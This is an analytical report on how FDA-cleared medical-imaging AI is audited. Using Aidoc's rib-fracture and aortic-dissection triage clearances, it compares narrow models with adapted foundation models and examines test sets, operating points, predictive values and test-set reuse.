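# Auditing narrow models and adapted foundation models in regulated medical imaging

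## Narrow models, foundation models and what an audit covers

Medical-imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and other images of the body, usually to help a radiologist find disease or decide which scan to read first. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such software as a medical device. Radiology has more of these devices than any other specialty, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

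Most of these devices contain a narrow model, trained for one task or a few closely related ones on data collected for that purpose. Some newer ones start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data so that developers can adapt it to many tasks. Auditing either kind means checking that the device does what its maker claims on the patients it will be used on, and that it keeps doing so after the sale. The audit covers test results, training data, the limits of the medical claim, later changes to the software and the record of failures. Whether this is easier with a narrow model depends a good deal on what "narrow" means.

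### One task, built two ways

Rib fractures on CT are a useful example because companies and researchers have built both kinds of model for them. Each rib runs diagonally through many CT slices, so breaks are easy to overlook. Marting, Borren and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning-based approach to automated rib fracture detection and CWIS classification*, report that readers miss 19.2–26.8% of these fractures.

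A narrow model begins with labelled scans. *Deep Rib Fracture Instance Segmentation and Classification from CT* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes the scans of 660 patients collected for the RibFrac Challenge, a public competition first held in 2020. Two radiologists wrote diagnostic reports, two more used the reports to outline each fracture by hand, and a fifth, with 20 years' experience, checked the outlines. A preliminary model then flagged unmarked spots as possible fractures, and the senior radiologist added the real ones to the labels. The team estimates that the first round of labelling had missed about a fifth of the fractures, so radiologists' labels can be incomplete even when they are called the "ground truth". The team used 420 scans for training, 80 for tuning and 160 for testing, and kept the test labels hidden.

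The team then trains its own model, a U-Net, which is a standard type of network for outlining structures in medical images. It takes in a block of the scan and scores every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) for how likely it is to belong to a fracture. The training program compares those scores with the radiologists' outlines, adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference, and repeats. The finished software discards specks under 200 voxels, keeps voxels that score above 0.1, joins touching ones into candidate fractures and gives each candidate a confidence equal to its average score. Someone still has to choose the confidence threshold for reporting a fracture, and a lower threshold finds more fractures but raises more false alarms.

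An adapted foundation model adds a stage before all this. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes the usual method, self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from the images themselves, without labels. In one version, the program hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in. In another, it gives two networks altered views of the same image and trains one to match the other's output. Both versions produce a base model that turns a scan into a long list of numbers, and scans that look alike in medically relevant ways should get similar lists.

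The developer then adapts the base model with a much smaller labelled set, either by fine-tuning its weights or by freezing them and training a small classifier on top. In *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model called VoxelFM on more than 137,000 CT studies, froze it, and added small classifiers for various tasks. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, but by how much depends on the task. With only 184 labelled scans, a classifier for COVID-19 scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 with the full training set. The drop was larger for blood clots in the lungs, where the classifier scored 0.63 with 1,019 labelled scans and 0.76 with all of them.

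Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells a triage device for rib fractures, which is software that flags suspected urgent scans for earlier reading but gives no diagnosis. In late 2024 Aidoc announced CARE1, a CT foundation model trained on millions of exams. It had already used CARE1 to retrain its rib-fracture software "with the addition of a pre-training layer", but it is unclear from this phrase whether the company froze the base model or fine-tuned it. The FDA cleared the new version, and in February 2025 Aidoc described it as the first triage device of its type powered by a foundation model.

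It is hard to predict how much the extra stage will change the result. Yang and colleagues trained the same network twice to find rib fractures, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained to outline 104 structures on CT. Average sensitivity (the share of fractures found, averaged over five permitted false-alarm rates) was 80.8% with random weights and 81.6% with pretrained weights. Adding an explicit map of the ribs to their original network helped more, raising sensitivity from 80.2% to 83.3%. The pretraining used labels, so this is weak evidence about self-supervised foundation models, and the team already had plenty of labelled fractures.

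The line between narrow models and foundation models is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because the two best detection entries in the original competition started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) does not count ordinary use of a network pretrained this way as use of a foundation model.

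### Three things "narrow" can mean

"Narrow" can describe a device's training data, its medical claim or its output, and a device can be narrow in one of these and broad in another.

Innolitics' *BriefCase, RIB Fractures Triage (RibFx)*, a copy of the FDA record for Aidoc's first rib-fracture version, from 2021, describes a device that looks narrow in its training data, claim and output. Aidoc trained it on rib-fracture images, claimed only that it flags scans with three or more acute rib fractures, and limited its output to an alert with a low-quality preview image. The version built on CARE1 has broad training data, but its claim is almost the same and it produces the same kind of alert. The RibFrac models have narrow training data but a broader task, since they must outline every fracture and, in a second track of the competition, name its type. They did badly at naming the type, and the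 organisers judged those results far from clinically usable.

The claim can also cover more findings while the output stays small. In 2026 the FDA reviewed a 510(k) submission from Aidoc for one triage device that covers air around the lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fracture or dislocation. A related product for abdominal CT covers 14 findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. Each finding produces little more than a notification. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes software with a wider output, which also shows where each abnormality lies on the image. Models that draft reports, such as the Aidoc tool in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), have an even wider output.

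The type of output a model produces matters separately from its training data. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues showed this by attaching both a set of yes-or-no classifiers and a report writer to the same frozen base model. The classifiers did better on all 18 chest findings they compared.

Under the FDA's rule for triage software, a device may not mark a location on the original image or remove a scan from the reading queue, and the normal reading process stays the default for every case. If the software misses a fracture, the scan therefore still gets the reading it would have had anyway, provided the radiologist does not start to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. This protection comes from the device's narrow output rather than narrow training, so it holds whether the company trained the model on a few hundred scans or several million.

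### Measuring performance

Aidoc tested the CARE1 version on 308 scans from five US sites, with three senior radiologists deciding the right answer for each. In the summary that the FDA published, the company gives percentages and the make-up of the test set, from which these counts follow:

| | Three or more acute fractures | Fewer or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 194 | 199 |
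| Total | 104 | 204 | 308 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the device flags, here 99 of 104, or 95.2%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, here 194 of 204, or 95.1%. "Disease-free" in this test means only free of the claimed condition, so a scan with two broken ribs belongs in the disease-free column. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here 99 of 109, or about 91%.

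A hospital would get a positive predictive value below 91%, because a third of the test scans were positive, which is probably a far higher share than a typical scanner produces in a week. The company reports 68.3%, which is what the same sensitivity and specificity give if one scan in ten is positive. At that rate, out of 1,000 scans, the device would correctly flag 95 of the 100 positive ones and wrongly flag 44 of the other 900. If only 20 in 1,000 were positive, the same device would raise 19 correct flags and 48 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to 28%.

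All of these figures depend on the operating point, the score above which the device raises a flag. The summary lists five. One of them lifts sensitivity to 98.1% and lowers specificity to 90.2%, which on this test set means three more true cases caught for ten more false alarms. (Two others have lower sensitivity than the default with the same 95.1% specificity, and it is hard to see why anyone would pick them.)

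The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random disease-free one, so it does not depend on the operating point. The 104 positive and 204 negative scans make 21,216 pairs, and an AUC of 97.2% means the model ranked roughly 20,600 of them correctly. A high AUC shows that a good threshold exists, but not that the vendor or the hospital has chosen one.

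Yang and colleagues' 81.6% and Aidoc's 95.2% also can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of individual fractures and the second is a share of scans with at least three fractures.

### The FDA routes

Most imaging AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. The vendor compares its device with a predicate, a device already on the market, and the FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent. Of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025, 1,376 were cleared this way, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

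A vendor with a new kind of device and no predicate can make a De Novo request. The FDA grants it if general rules for all devices, alone or with special rules for the new type, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Later vendors can then use the device as a predicate and file a 510(k), as FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) explains. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in class III, the highest-risk class. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the vendor can then submit a new request with more information or apply for premarket approval, which requires evidence about the device itself rather than a comparison with a predicate. Premarket approval is rare for AI. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found 16 cases among 1,247 devices, along with 36 De Novo authorizations.

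A company that changes its own cleared device may be able to file a Special 510(k). According to FDA's *How To Prepare A Special 510(k)*, the change must either need no new performance data or be one the vendor can test by well-established methods and report in summary form. FDA aims to finish its review within 30 days, compared with 90 for a Traditional 510(k). Aidoc's first rib-fracture version was cleared through a Traditional 510(k), with Aidoc's own lung-clot device as the predicate. The CARE1 version was submitted as a Special 510(k), and the FDA database shows that the agency received it on 15 November 2024 and reached a decision 26 days later, on 11 December.

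### Who checks what

The vendor does most of the checking. It holds the training data, writes the test plan and runs the pivotal study, the main test of performance submitted to the regulator. For triage software, the FDA requires a detailed description of the algorithm, test protocols fixed in advance, and enough test cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance in each. FDA reviewers judge what the vendor sends and do not normally run the device on scans of their own, though investigators can ask to see a company's design records.

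A hospital knows things that neither the vendor nor the FDA can know, such as which scanners it owns and how common rib fractures are among its patients, which affects the model's positive predictive value. It can also run acceptance testing, which checks the model on its own patients before use. It knows far less about how the vendor made the model. For that it has the labelling and sometimes a public fact sheet, such as Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Rib Fracture*, which covers the February 2023 version, the one before CARE1.

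Outside researchers work from public records and the few trials that exist. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials. Only three of the 1,357 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Nearly everything known about the rest, including the narrow models, concerns how well they read images.

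### The question in dispute

The case for narrow models is that an auditor can get to the bottom of them. A person could look through all 420 RibFrac training scans, see which hospital and scanners they came from, and confirm that none of them turns up in the test. Nobody will look through millions of exams. A foundation model also concentrates risk, since any defect or bias in it may spread to every device built on it, as Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, warn. And the evidence on adapted models is thin. Of 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 24.5% had confirmed validation on independent outside data, and 1.4% reported whether the model's stated confidence could be trusted. (They did not run the same count for narrow models, which may be no better.)

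Defenders of foundation models can reply that patients encounter only the finished device. If it performs well on scans from hospitals outside its training data, the origin of its weights seems to matter little. Small training sets also carry risks. The RibFrac scans came from two scanner models, and a network trained on them may have learned patterns that fail on a third. Niu and colleagues list better generalization across sites, scanners and populations among the main promises of broad pretraining. Aidoc makes a similar argument for CARE1, but it has a commercial interest and relies on internal tests.

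Much of the disagreement is about how far testing the finished device can replace knowing what it was trained on. A study of 308 scans supports conclusions only about similar scans, and only if none of the 308 was also in the pretraining data. It provides little evidence about smaller groups. Aidoc's test set had 41 scans from Toshiba machines. If a third of those were positive, as in the whole set, one more missed case would cut sensitivity on Toshiba scanners by about seven percentage points. Someone who trusts narrow models would respond by inspecting the training data, while someone who trusts foundation models would test more scans.

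## What the FDA tests before clearing an image-reading device

The FDA relies mostly on tests of the finished device. Its binding requirements for triage software cover the algorithm's design, the test set, the results and the labelling, and none refers to training data. A vendor therefore faces the same requirements whether it trained a model from scratch on a few hundred scans or adapted one already trained on millions.

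The requirements are the "special controls" for this type of device. They date from a De Novo request that the FDA granted in February 2018. The agency added them to the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 892.2080) through an order in the Federal Register (FDA, 2020).

In May 2025 the FDA cleared a new version of Aidoc's triage software for aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours. The public record, K251406 (FDA, 2025), consists of a clearance letter and a summary that Aidoc prepared. It is short but shows most of the steps in a premarket file.

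### From intended use to test set

A submission starts with the device's intended use, which determines what the vendor has to prove. Aidoc's device analyses contrast-enhanced CT scans of the chest, the abdomen or both, in patients aged 18 or over, and alerts specialists to suspected dissections. The previous version's intended use covered only scans that include the chest, so the new one appears to add scans of the abdomen alone. Aidoc doesn't report how many abdomen-only scans were in its test set, and readers of the summary can't check how well the device does on them.

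The predicate is that previous version. Aidoc says the two are identical in most respects and differ mainly in "changes in algorithm training process" and in performance, but it doesn't explain what changed in the training. It argues that both versions raise the same types of safety and effectiveness questions, namely whether they triage scans accurately. A reviewer who accepts this would treat a new training method as a reason to measure accuracy again, but not as a new kind of risk.

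The vendor must also describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, limitations and "each major component or block", according to the special controls in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A base model would presumably count as a major component, so the FDA's reviewers should learn that there is one. The public learns much less from Aidoc's summary, which describes an algorithm trained on "images of the pathology" that people had labelled for the presence of the finding. The summary's only hint of a base model is that it lists Aidoc's rib-fracture software, in the version built on CARE1, as a reference device.

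The pivotal study used 509 existing scans from five US sites, 205 of which showed a dissection. Aidoc kept these scans from the algorithm's developers, because developers who can see the test set may tune the software to it, even unintentionally. The company states that the test cases were "distinct in time or center" from the training cases, so a scan taken at a training hospital a year later would qualify. The same sentence refers to the previous version's clearance, so it is unclear whether "training cases" includes data Aidoc has added since.

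Three senior board-certified radiologists decided which scans really showed a dissection. Aidoc does not report how often they disagreed or how they settled it.

### Passing the test

Aidoc set a goal of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. To pass, the device had to have a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) whose lower end was above 80% for each measure. This stops a vendor from passing on a lucky score in a small study. If the test had included only 41 dissections and the device had flagged 38, sensitivity would still have been 92.7%, but the lower bound would have been barely above 80%.

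| | Result | Scans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.7% | 190 of 205 | 88.2–95.8% |
| Specificity | 92.8% | 282 of 304 | 89.2–95.4% |

(Aidoc publishes the percentages and the totals, and the number of correct answers follows from them.)

The device passed easily, but the goal was not very demanding. Aidoc also offers four alternative operating points. The least sensitive misses 28 of the 205 dissections and still passes, with a lower bound of 80.9%. The summary contains no clinical reason for setting the goal at 80%. It is also unclear whether Aidoc chose the alternative operating points before or after seeing the test results. If it chose them afterwards, their figures are probably slightly inflated.

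Aidoc reports a positive predictive value of 24.7%, meaning that about three in four alerts would be false. On the test set itself the figure is far higher, since 190 of the 212 flagged scans, or 90%, did show a dissection. The company must have recalculated it for a population in which dissection is rarer. It does not state how rare, but the number can be recovered. The odds that a flagged scan is truly positive equal the odds before the test multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate:

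- odds after a flag: 0.247 / 0.753 = 0.328
- likelihood ratio: 0.927 / 0.072 = 12.8
- odds before the test: 0.328 / 12.8 = 0.0256, or a prevalence of about 2.5%

In the study, 40.3% of scans were positive, about sixteen times the 2.5% prevalence. At 2.5%, 1,000 scans would include 25 dissections, and the device would produce about 23 correct alerts and 71 false ones. The summary also gives a negative predictive value of 99.8%, but at this prevalence software that never flagged anything would score 97.5%.

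The study is still legitimate. Vendors enrich their test sets with positive cases because they would otherwise need far more scans. At natural prevalence, Aidoc would have needed about 8,200 scans to find 205 dissections.

The special controls also require evidence of "effective triage", such as a shorter time to review. Aidoc measured how long the software takes to fetch a scan, analyse it and send an alert. The average was 10.7 seconds, compared with 38.0 for the previous version. Aidoc concludes that the device achieves early triage "in the range of several minutes", but it did not test whether radiologists opened the flagged scans sooner.

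The public summary has some errors too. Aidoc says it timed the alerts for all true positives but gives their number as 212, which is the 190 true positives plus the 22 false positives. The table of patients' ages also covers 212 people, so it seems to leave out everyone whose scan the device did not flag. The conclusion names the wrong disease, pulmonary embolism, apparently left over from another Aidoc file.

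### Subgroups and labelling

The FDA requires enough test cases from each important group of patients because a device can perform well on average but badly for one group.

Aidoc's summary describes the test set but doesn't report how well the device did in each group. The test used 174 scans from Siemens machines, 141 from GE, 112 from Philips and 82 from Toshiba. Of the 205 patients with a dissection, 73 were women. The device missed 15 dissections. If all 15 had been in women, sensitivity would have been 79% for women and 100% for men. That is very unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. The FDA's reviewers may well have had a breakdown by group that would rule it out.

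The same table shows that about half of the men in the test set had a dissection (132 of 259), compared with 29% of the women (73 of 250). Dissection is more common in men, so the imbalance may be natural. Still, a model that had learned the shortcut of treating male anatomy as weak evidence of dissection would score higher on this test, and only results split by sex would reveal that.

The last part of the file is the labelling that goes to the hospital. For triage software, it must describe the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the device may fail. It must also summarize the test results with their statistical uncertainty, and analyze them by relevant confounders, such as disease stage or scanner type, that could distort the result. A hospital that buys the device may therefore have better subgroup information than a researcher with only the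 public summary.

### When the device marks or diagnoses

The FDA requires more evidence for software that does more than alert the radiologist. The special controls for devices that mark suspicious areas, and for those that characterize lesions as possible cancer, require manufacturers to show that radiologists read images better with the device than without it.

Vendors usually get this evidence from a reader study, in which a group of radiologists interprets a set of cases with and without the software and the vendor compares the two sets of readings. Software that is accurate on its own may not improve their readings, because radiologists may dismiss its correct marks, or follow its wrong ones and do worse than they would unaided.

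In June 2025 the FDA codified controls for software that both detects and diagnoses, such as a program that finds a fracture and describes its type. The vendor must test the software alone, including how accurately it locates each finding, and must also show that it improves radiologists' performance. The readers in the study have to match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. The test set must represent typical patients, and the vendor may add extra cases only to get enough from important groups. (The rules leave some room on method, since a vendor may use standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable".)

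The FDA therefore requires stronger evidence for a device that offers a diagnosis than for a triage device that only sends alerts, even if the first is a small model trained on a single disease and the second is a foundation model. This seems right given the immediate danger to patients, because a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a missed alert. It also means that a model doesn't face extra testing because it was trained more broadly.

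### What the file shows about pretraining

The most direct question about pretraining appears in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), FDA's draft guidance on what vendors should submit for AI devices. Guidance is not binding even when final, but vendors have good reason to follow it because it describes what reviewers expect.

In the draft, the FDA asks a vendor that used a pretrained model to specify the pretraining dataset and explain how it obtained the model. For both training and test data, it asks for the names of the clinical sites, the collection dates, and each dataset's size and known limitations. The model description should be detailed enough to "enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". A team that trained on 420 scans could probably do this. It is much harder for a company whose base model was trained on millions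 of exams, and harder still for one that licensed its base model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the draft does not directly address third-party or open-source foundation models, or the practical limits on disclosing where data came from.

The draft's standard for independence is also stricter than Aidoc's "time or center." Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Aidoc had five, enough to meet the suggested number, but its summary does not establish that they were different from the development sites. A vendor using a base model trained on scans from very many hospitals may struggle to find a site that contributed none.

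The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft, which it put on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal year 2026. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

The parts of a premarket file differ a good deal in how much they could tell a reviewer about pretraining:

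| Part of the file | What it could show about pretraining |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Nothing |
| Comparison with the predicate | That the training method changed |
| Algorithm description | That the device has a base model, if the vendor lists it as a component |
| Training-data description | The pretraining dataset, if the vendor follows the draft guidance |
| Test-set independence | Whether the base model had already seen the test scans, if the vendor checks the pretraining data too |
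| Radiologists' ground truth | Nothing |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Nothing directly, only how the finished device did on the test scans |
| Subgroup results | A weakness that may come from pretraining, without its cause |
| Reader study | Nothing directly, only how radiologists did with the device |

Most of the useful entries depend on what the vendor chooses to disclose or check, and most don't have to be made public. In the draft, the FDA recommends that public summaries give the size and source of the development data and explain how the vendor kept test data independent. It does not list pretrained models as a separate item for these summaries, and vendors may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

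### Whether testing the finished device is enough

A defender of this approach could argue that the pivotal study tests the exact software hospitals will use, including whatever pretraining did to its weights. If pretraining introduced a defect that matters, it will show up in the results as additional mistakes. Inspecting the training data is a poor substitute, because nobody can predict from a set of scans that a model trained on them will have a sensitivity of 92.7%. The test is also fair, since narrow and adapted models must both exceed the same 80% threshold.

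This argument is strong for common failures but much weaker for rare ones. Suppose the device always misses an unusual form of dissection that makes up 1% of cases. A random sample of 205 dissections would contain about two of these on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Two such cases would be hard to notice among the 15 misses, and the device could pass the test with 28. A hospital network that sees thousands of dissections would have these cases missed repeatedly.

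A larger test set helps with rare cases, but not if every scan in it shares the same peculiarity. The FDA's draft gives the example of a training set in which all the diseased patients were imaged on the same machine. A model trained on those scans may learn to recognize the machine rather than the disease. If the test set has the same pattern, the model will still score well, and adding a thousand similar scans will only narrow the confidence interval around a misleading score.

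Both problems also affect narrow models, so they are not an objection to foundation models in particular. But an auditor can more easily use a narrow model's training data to decide what to test. For example, an auditor who knows that the RibFrac scans came from two scanner models knows to test the network on a third. A pretraining set of millions of exams may have fewer gaps of this sort, but they are harder to find. Knowledge of the training data is probably most useful for designing the test and checking that the test scans were new to the model.

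The FDA acknowledges in the draft that testing before sale may not completely control the risks, because patients, diseases and equipment change. But it generally does not require a 510(k) submission to include a plan for monitoring performance unless the special controls for that type of device require one, and the controls for triage software do not.

### How much evidence vendors report

Aidoc's dissection study is fairly informative by the standards of the field. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, about 77% of them in radiology. Vendors disclosed for only 305 devices whether they had collected their data prospectively, by following new patients, or retrospectively, from existing records. Of those devices, 49 had prospective data and four had both kinds. Test site locations were available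 for 127 devices, with a median of four sites. The median reported sample size was 300. Six devices had a randomized trial.

Trials are especially rare in radiology. Lunde found registered trials for three of 1,059 radiology devices, or 0.3%, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiovascular medicine. This may be partly because vendors can test image-reading software cheaply on stored scans, which is much less practical for a device that guides treatment.

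Demographic reporting has probably improved. The review of devices cleared up to 2023 found demographic characteristics for 4.5% of them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found data on sex for 43.5% of 168 devices authorized in 2024, and data on race or ethnicity for 15.5%. The two teams may have counted different things, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is.

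Knowing who was in a test is also less useful than knowing how the device performed for each group of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examines 545 validation studies of radiology products on the market. Researchers reported the number of patients by age, sex or race in 392 studies, but only 77 also included results for those groups. Like most of those 392 studies, Aidoc's summary gives the number of women but not the device's sensitivity for them.

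These counts cover only what vendors and researchers published, and the FDA's reviewers often see more. They also don't separate narrow models from adapted foundation models. But nearly all the devices cleared up to 2023 must be narrow, because the rib-fracture version of Aidoc's CARE1, which Aidoc says was the first adapted foundation model to be cleared, came in December 2024. In principle, the narrow models' training data were small enough to inspect and their claims simple enough to test thoroughly, but few vendors published enough for an outsider to tell whether anyone had done either.

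## What clearance records show when a foundation model replaces a narrow one

The FDA has cleared Aidoc's rib-fracture software three times, in April 2021, February 2023 and December 2024. The first two versions were narrow, and the company says the third runs on its CARE1 foundation model. The alert stayed the same, the medical claim changed only slightly, and Aidoc seems to have used the same test for the last two versions. The three records are probably the closest the public can get to comparing a narrow device with its foundation-model replacement.

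### Three clearances

For the 2021 version, K202992, Aidoc gathered what it called an "entirely new data set" of 279 chest CT scans from three sites, one of them outside the United States. It used no patient's data for both training and testing, according to Innolitics's copy of the record. The software missed three of the 91 scans that showed three or more acute fractures and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 188. Aidoc also found that, in 67 correctly flagged cases at the two US sites, radiologists working in the ordinary way took an average of 89.4 minutes to open the scan, while the software's alert arrived after an average of 4.2 minutes. For the next two versions, Aidoc only compared the alert's speed with the previous version's.

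Aidoc tested the 2023 version, K230020, on 308 chest scans from five US sites. Innolitics' *BriefCase*, a copy of the clearance record, shows that Aidoc filed a Special 510(k), the faster route for changes to a company's own device, and that the FDA cleared it in 29 days. Aidoc attributed the new version's different performance to "training the subject device on a larger data set".

The explanation for the December 2024 version, K243548, is vaguer. In the summary released by the FDA (2024), Aidoc attributes the difference mostly to "changes in algorithm training process". It doesn't mention CARE1 or pretraining, and describes the old and new versions as sharing "the same design of deep learning algorithm". Reut Yalon, Aidoc's chief product officer, called the change "a paradigm shift" when the company announced the clearance to the press (Aidoc, 2025).

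| | K202992 | K230020 | K243548 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | April 2021 | February 2023 | December 2024 |
| Stated change from the predicate | Trained on rib fractures instead of lung clots | Larger training set | "Changes in algorithm training process" |
| Scans covered by the claim | Chest CT | Chest CT | Any CT that includes the ribs |
| Test set | 279 scans, 3 sites | 308 scans, 5 sites | 308 scans, 5 sites |
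| Sensitivity | 96.7% | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| Specificity | 90.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| AUC | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

The 2021 figures come from different scans, so they can't be compared directly with the later ones.

### From two missed scans to five

Aidoc publishes only percentages for both versions, so readers have to calculate the number of errors. For the 2023 version, the table of patients by sex and its footnote on ten patients of unknown sex add up to 104 positive and 204 negative scans, the same totals as for the CARE1 version. A sensitivity of 98.08% therefore means that 102 of the 104 positive scans were classified correctly, and a specificity of 93.14% means that 190 of the 204 negative scans were.

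| | 2023 version | CARE1 version |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scans missed, of 104 | 2 | 5 |
| Negative scans flagged, of 204 | 14 | 10 |
| All errors, of 308 | 16 | 15 |

Aidoc appears to have used the same 308 scans twice, though it never says so outright. It writes that the test cases were distinct in time or center from the training cases, "as was used for the most recent clearance (K230020)". The wording is garbled but seems to refer to an existing test set. The tables of age, sex and scanner manufacturer are also identical in the two summaries, including the ten patients of unknown sex.

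Reuse of the test set is the more likely explanation, because the new sensitivity and specificity, along with their confidence intervals, also fit 104 positives and 204 negatives. Someone could instead have pasted the old tables into the new summary by mistake. The document has other slips of this kind, including a conclusion about pulmonary embolism, an error that also appears in the later dissection summary.

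At these rates, in a hospital where one scan in ten is positive, the older version would miss about two positive scans out of 1,000 scans and raise 62 false alarms, while the CARE1 version would miss about five and raise 44. That could be a sensible tradeoff for a triage device, since a missed scan still gets its normal reading and staff may start to ignore alerts that are often wrong. Aidoc doesn't say whether it intended this tradeoff.

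Some of the change probably comes from where Aidoc set the threshold, rather than from the model. Both summaries list extra operating points, which allow a fairer comparison:

| False flags, of 204 | Missed by the 2023 version | Missed by the CARE1 version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | not reported | 3 |
| 14 | 2 (default) | not reported |
| 10 | 12 | 5 (default) |

The two versions differ by one scan with 20 false flags. The CARE1 version looks much better with ten, but I would not rely much on that row.

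 Aidoc chose the older version's strict setting to be as specific as possible while still passing the 80% goal for sensitivity, and 92 of 104 is the lowest count that passes. A slightly lower threshold might have caught more fractures with the same ten false flags. This does happen with the CARE1 version, which has operating points with five, eight and twelve misses, all at ten false flags. (The last of these matches the older version's figures exactly, and its entry in the table starts with the words "Sensitivity was", as the sentence in the 2023 summary does. It may be a leftover.)

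The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell slightly, from 98.0% to 97.2%. Aidoc had set a goal of an AUC above 95%. The lower end of the confidence interval was 96.6% for the older version and 95.5% for the CARE1 version, so the new one passed more narrowly.

### Whether chance could explain the difference

When two versions read the same scans, only the scans on which they disagree help show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The exact McNemar test gives the probability, called the p value, that the disagreements would then split at least as unevenly as they did. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p value is below 5%.

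Aidoc has not published which scans each version got wrong, but there are only three possibilities for the missed fractures:

| Missed by both | Missed only by the 2023 version | Missed only by the CARE1 version | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.45 |

The first row has three disagreements, all against the CARE1 version. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four, so the p value is 0.25. For the false flags, the p value is lowest, at 0.125, if the CARE1 version cleared four scans that the older one had flagged and added no new errors. So neither difference can be significant at 5%, whatever the unpublished results are.

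A rough 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a fall of six to eight percentage points to a rise of up to two, depending on how the errors overlap. The test could easily have missed a real fall of five points, which would matter to a large hospital network, so it doesn't show that the two versions are equally good.

The test also could not have shown that the foundation model improved sensitivity. A p value below 5% requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. The older version had missed only two scans, so even a foundation model that missed none could have beaten it on only two, giving a p value of 0.5. Aidoc mentions "potentially greater accuracy" in its announcement, and these results neither support that nor rule it out.

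### Reusing a test set

Because Aidoc tested each version on the same scans, none of the difference in scores came from one test set being harder than the other. Readers get the full benefit of this only if the company publishes how often the versions disagreed.

The danger is that a test set gradually stops being new. Developers who learn which scans the software missed can collect more training scans like them. Even if they see nothing but the overall score, they can keep the versions that score well and drop the rest. Suppose a company builds ten candidate models, each with a true sensitivity of 93%, and tries them all on the same 104 positive scans. The scores will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will typically be around 96% or 97%. If the company submits that one, its published sensitivity will be too high by three or four points. (The effect is smaller if the candidates tend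 to make the same mistakes, as versions of one product probably would.)

Aidoc writes that it kept the test data away from algorithm development and managed its use under quality procedures. If it ran the test once for each version, the harm from reuse is probably very small. The AUC also went down the second time, which is mildly reassuring because software tuned to these scans would be expected to do better. But Aidoc doesn't report how many times it ran the test, and outsiders have no way to find out.

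A reused test set can also fail to cover a device's new claim. The 2023 version was for chest CT, while the CARE1 version is for any CT that includes the ribs, presumably including abdominal scans that show the lower ribs. Aidoc's 2023 test set included only chest CT. If the CARE1 version's pivotal study used the same 308 scans, it didn't test any of the scan types that the new claim added.

Aidoc's assurance that its test data were independent of its training data has also weakened over the three versions. In 2021 it ruled out any overlap of patients between the two sets. Since 2023 it has said only that the cases were distinct in time or center, so two scans of the same patient, taken a year apart, could be used one for training and the other for testing. It is also unclear whether "the cases used to train the algorithm" include the millions of exams used to pretrain CARE1.

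### What a 26-day review covers

The 26-day review of the CARE1 version was normal for a Special 510(k), which takes less time partly because FDA reviewers read less. According to FDA's *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019), they do not look at the complete test reports that they typically request for a Traditional 510(k). They rely instead on summaries, the company's own design controls and the agency's earlier review of the device.

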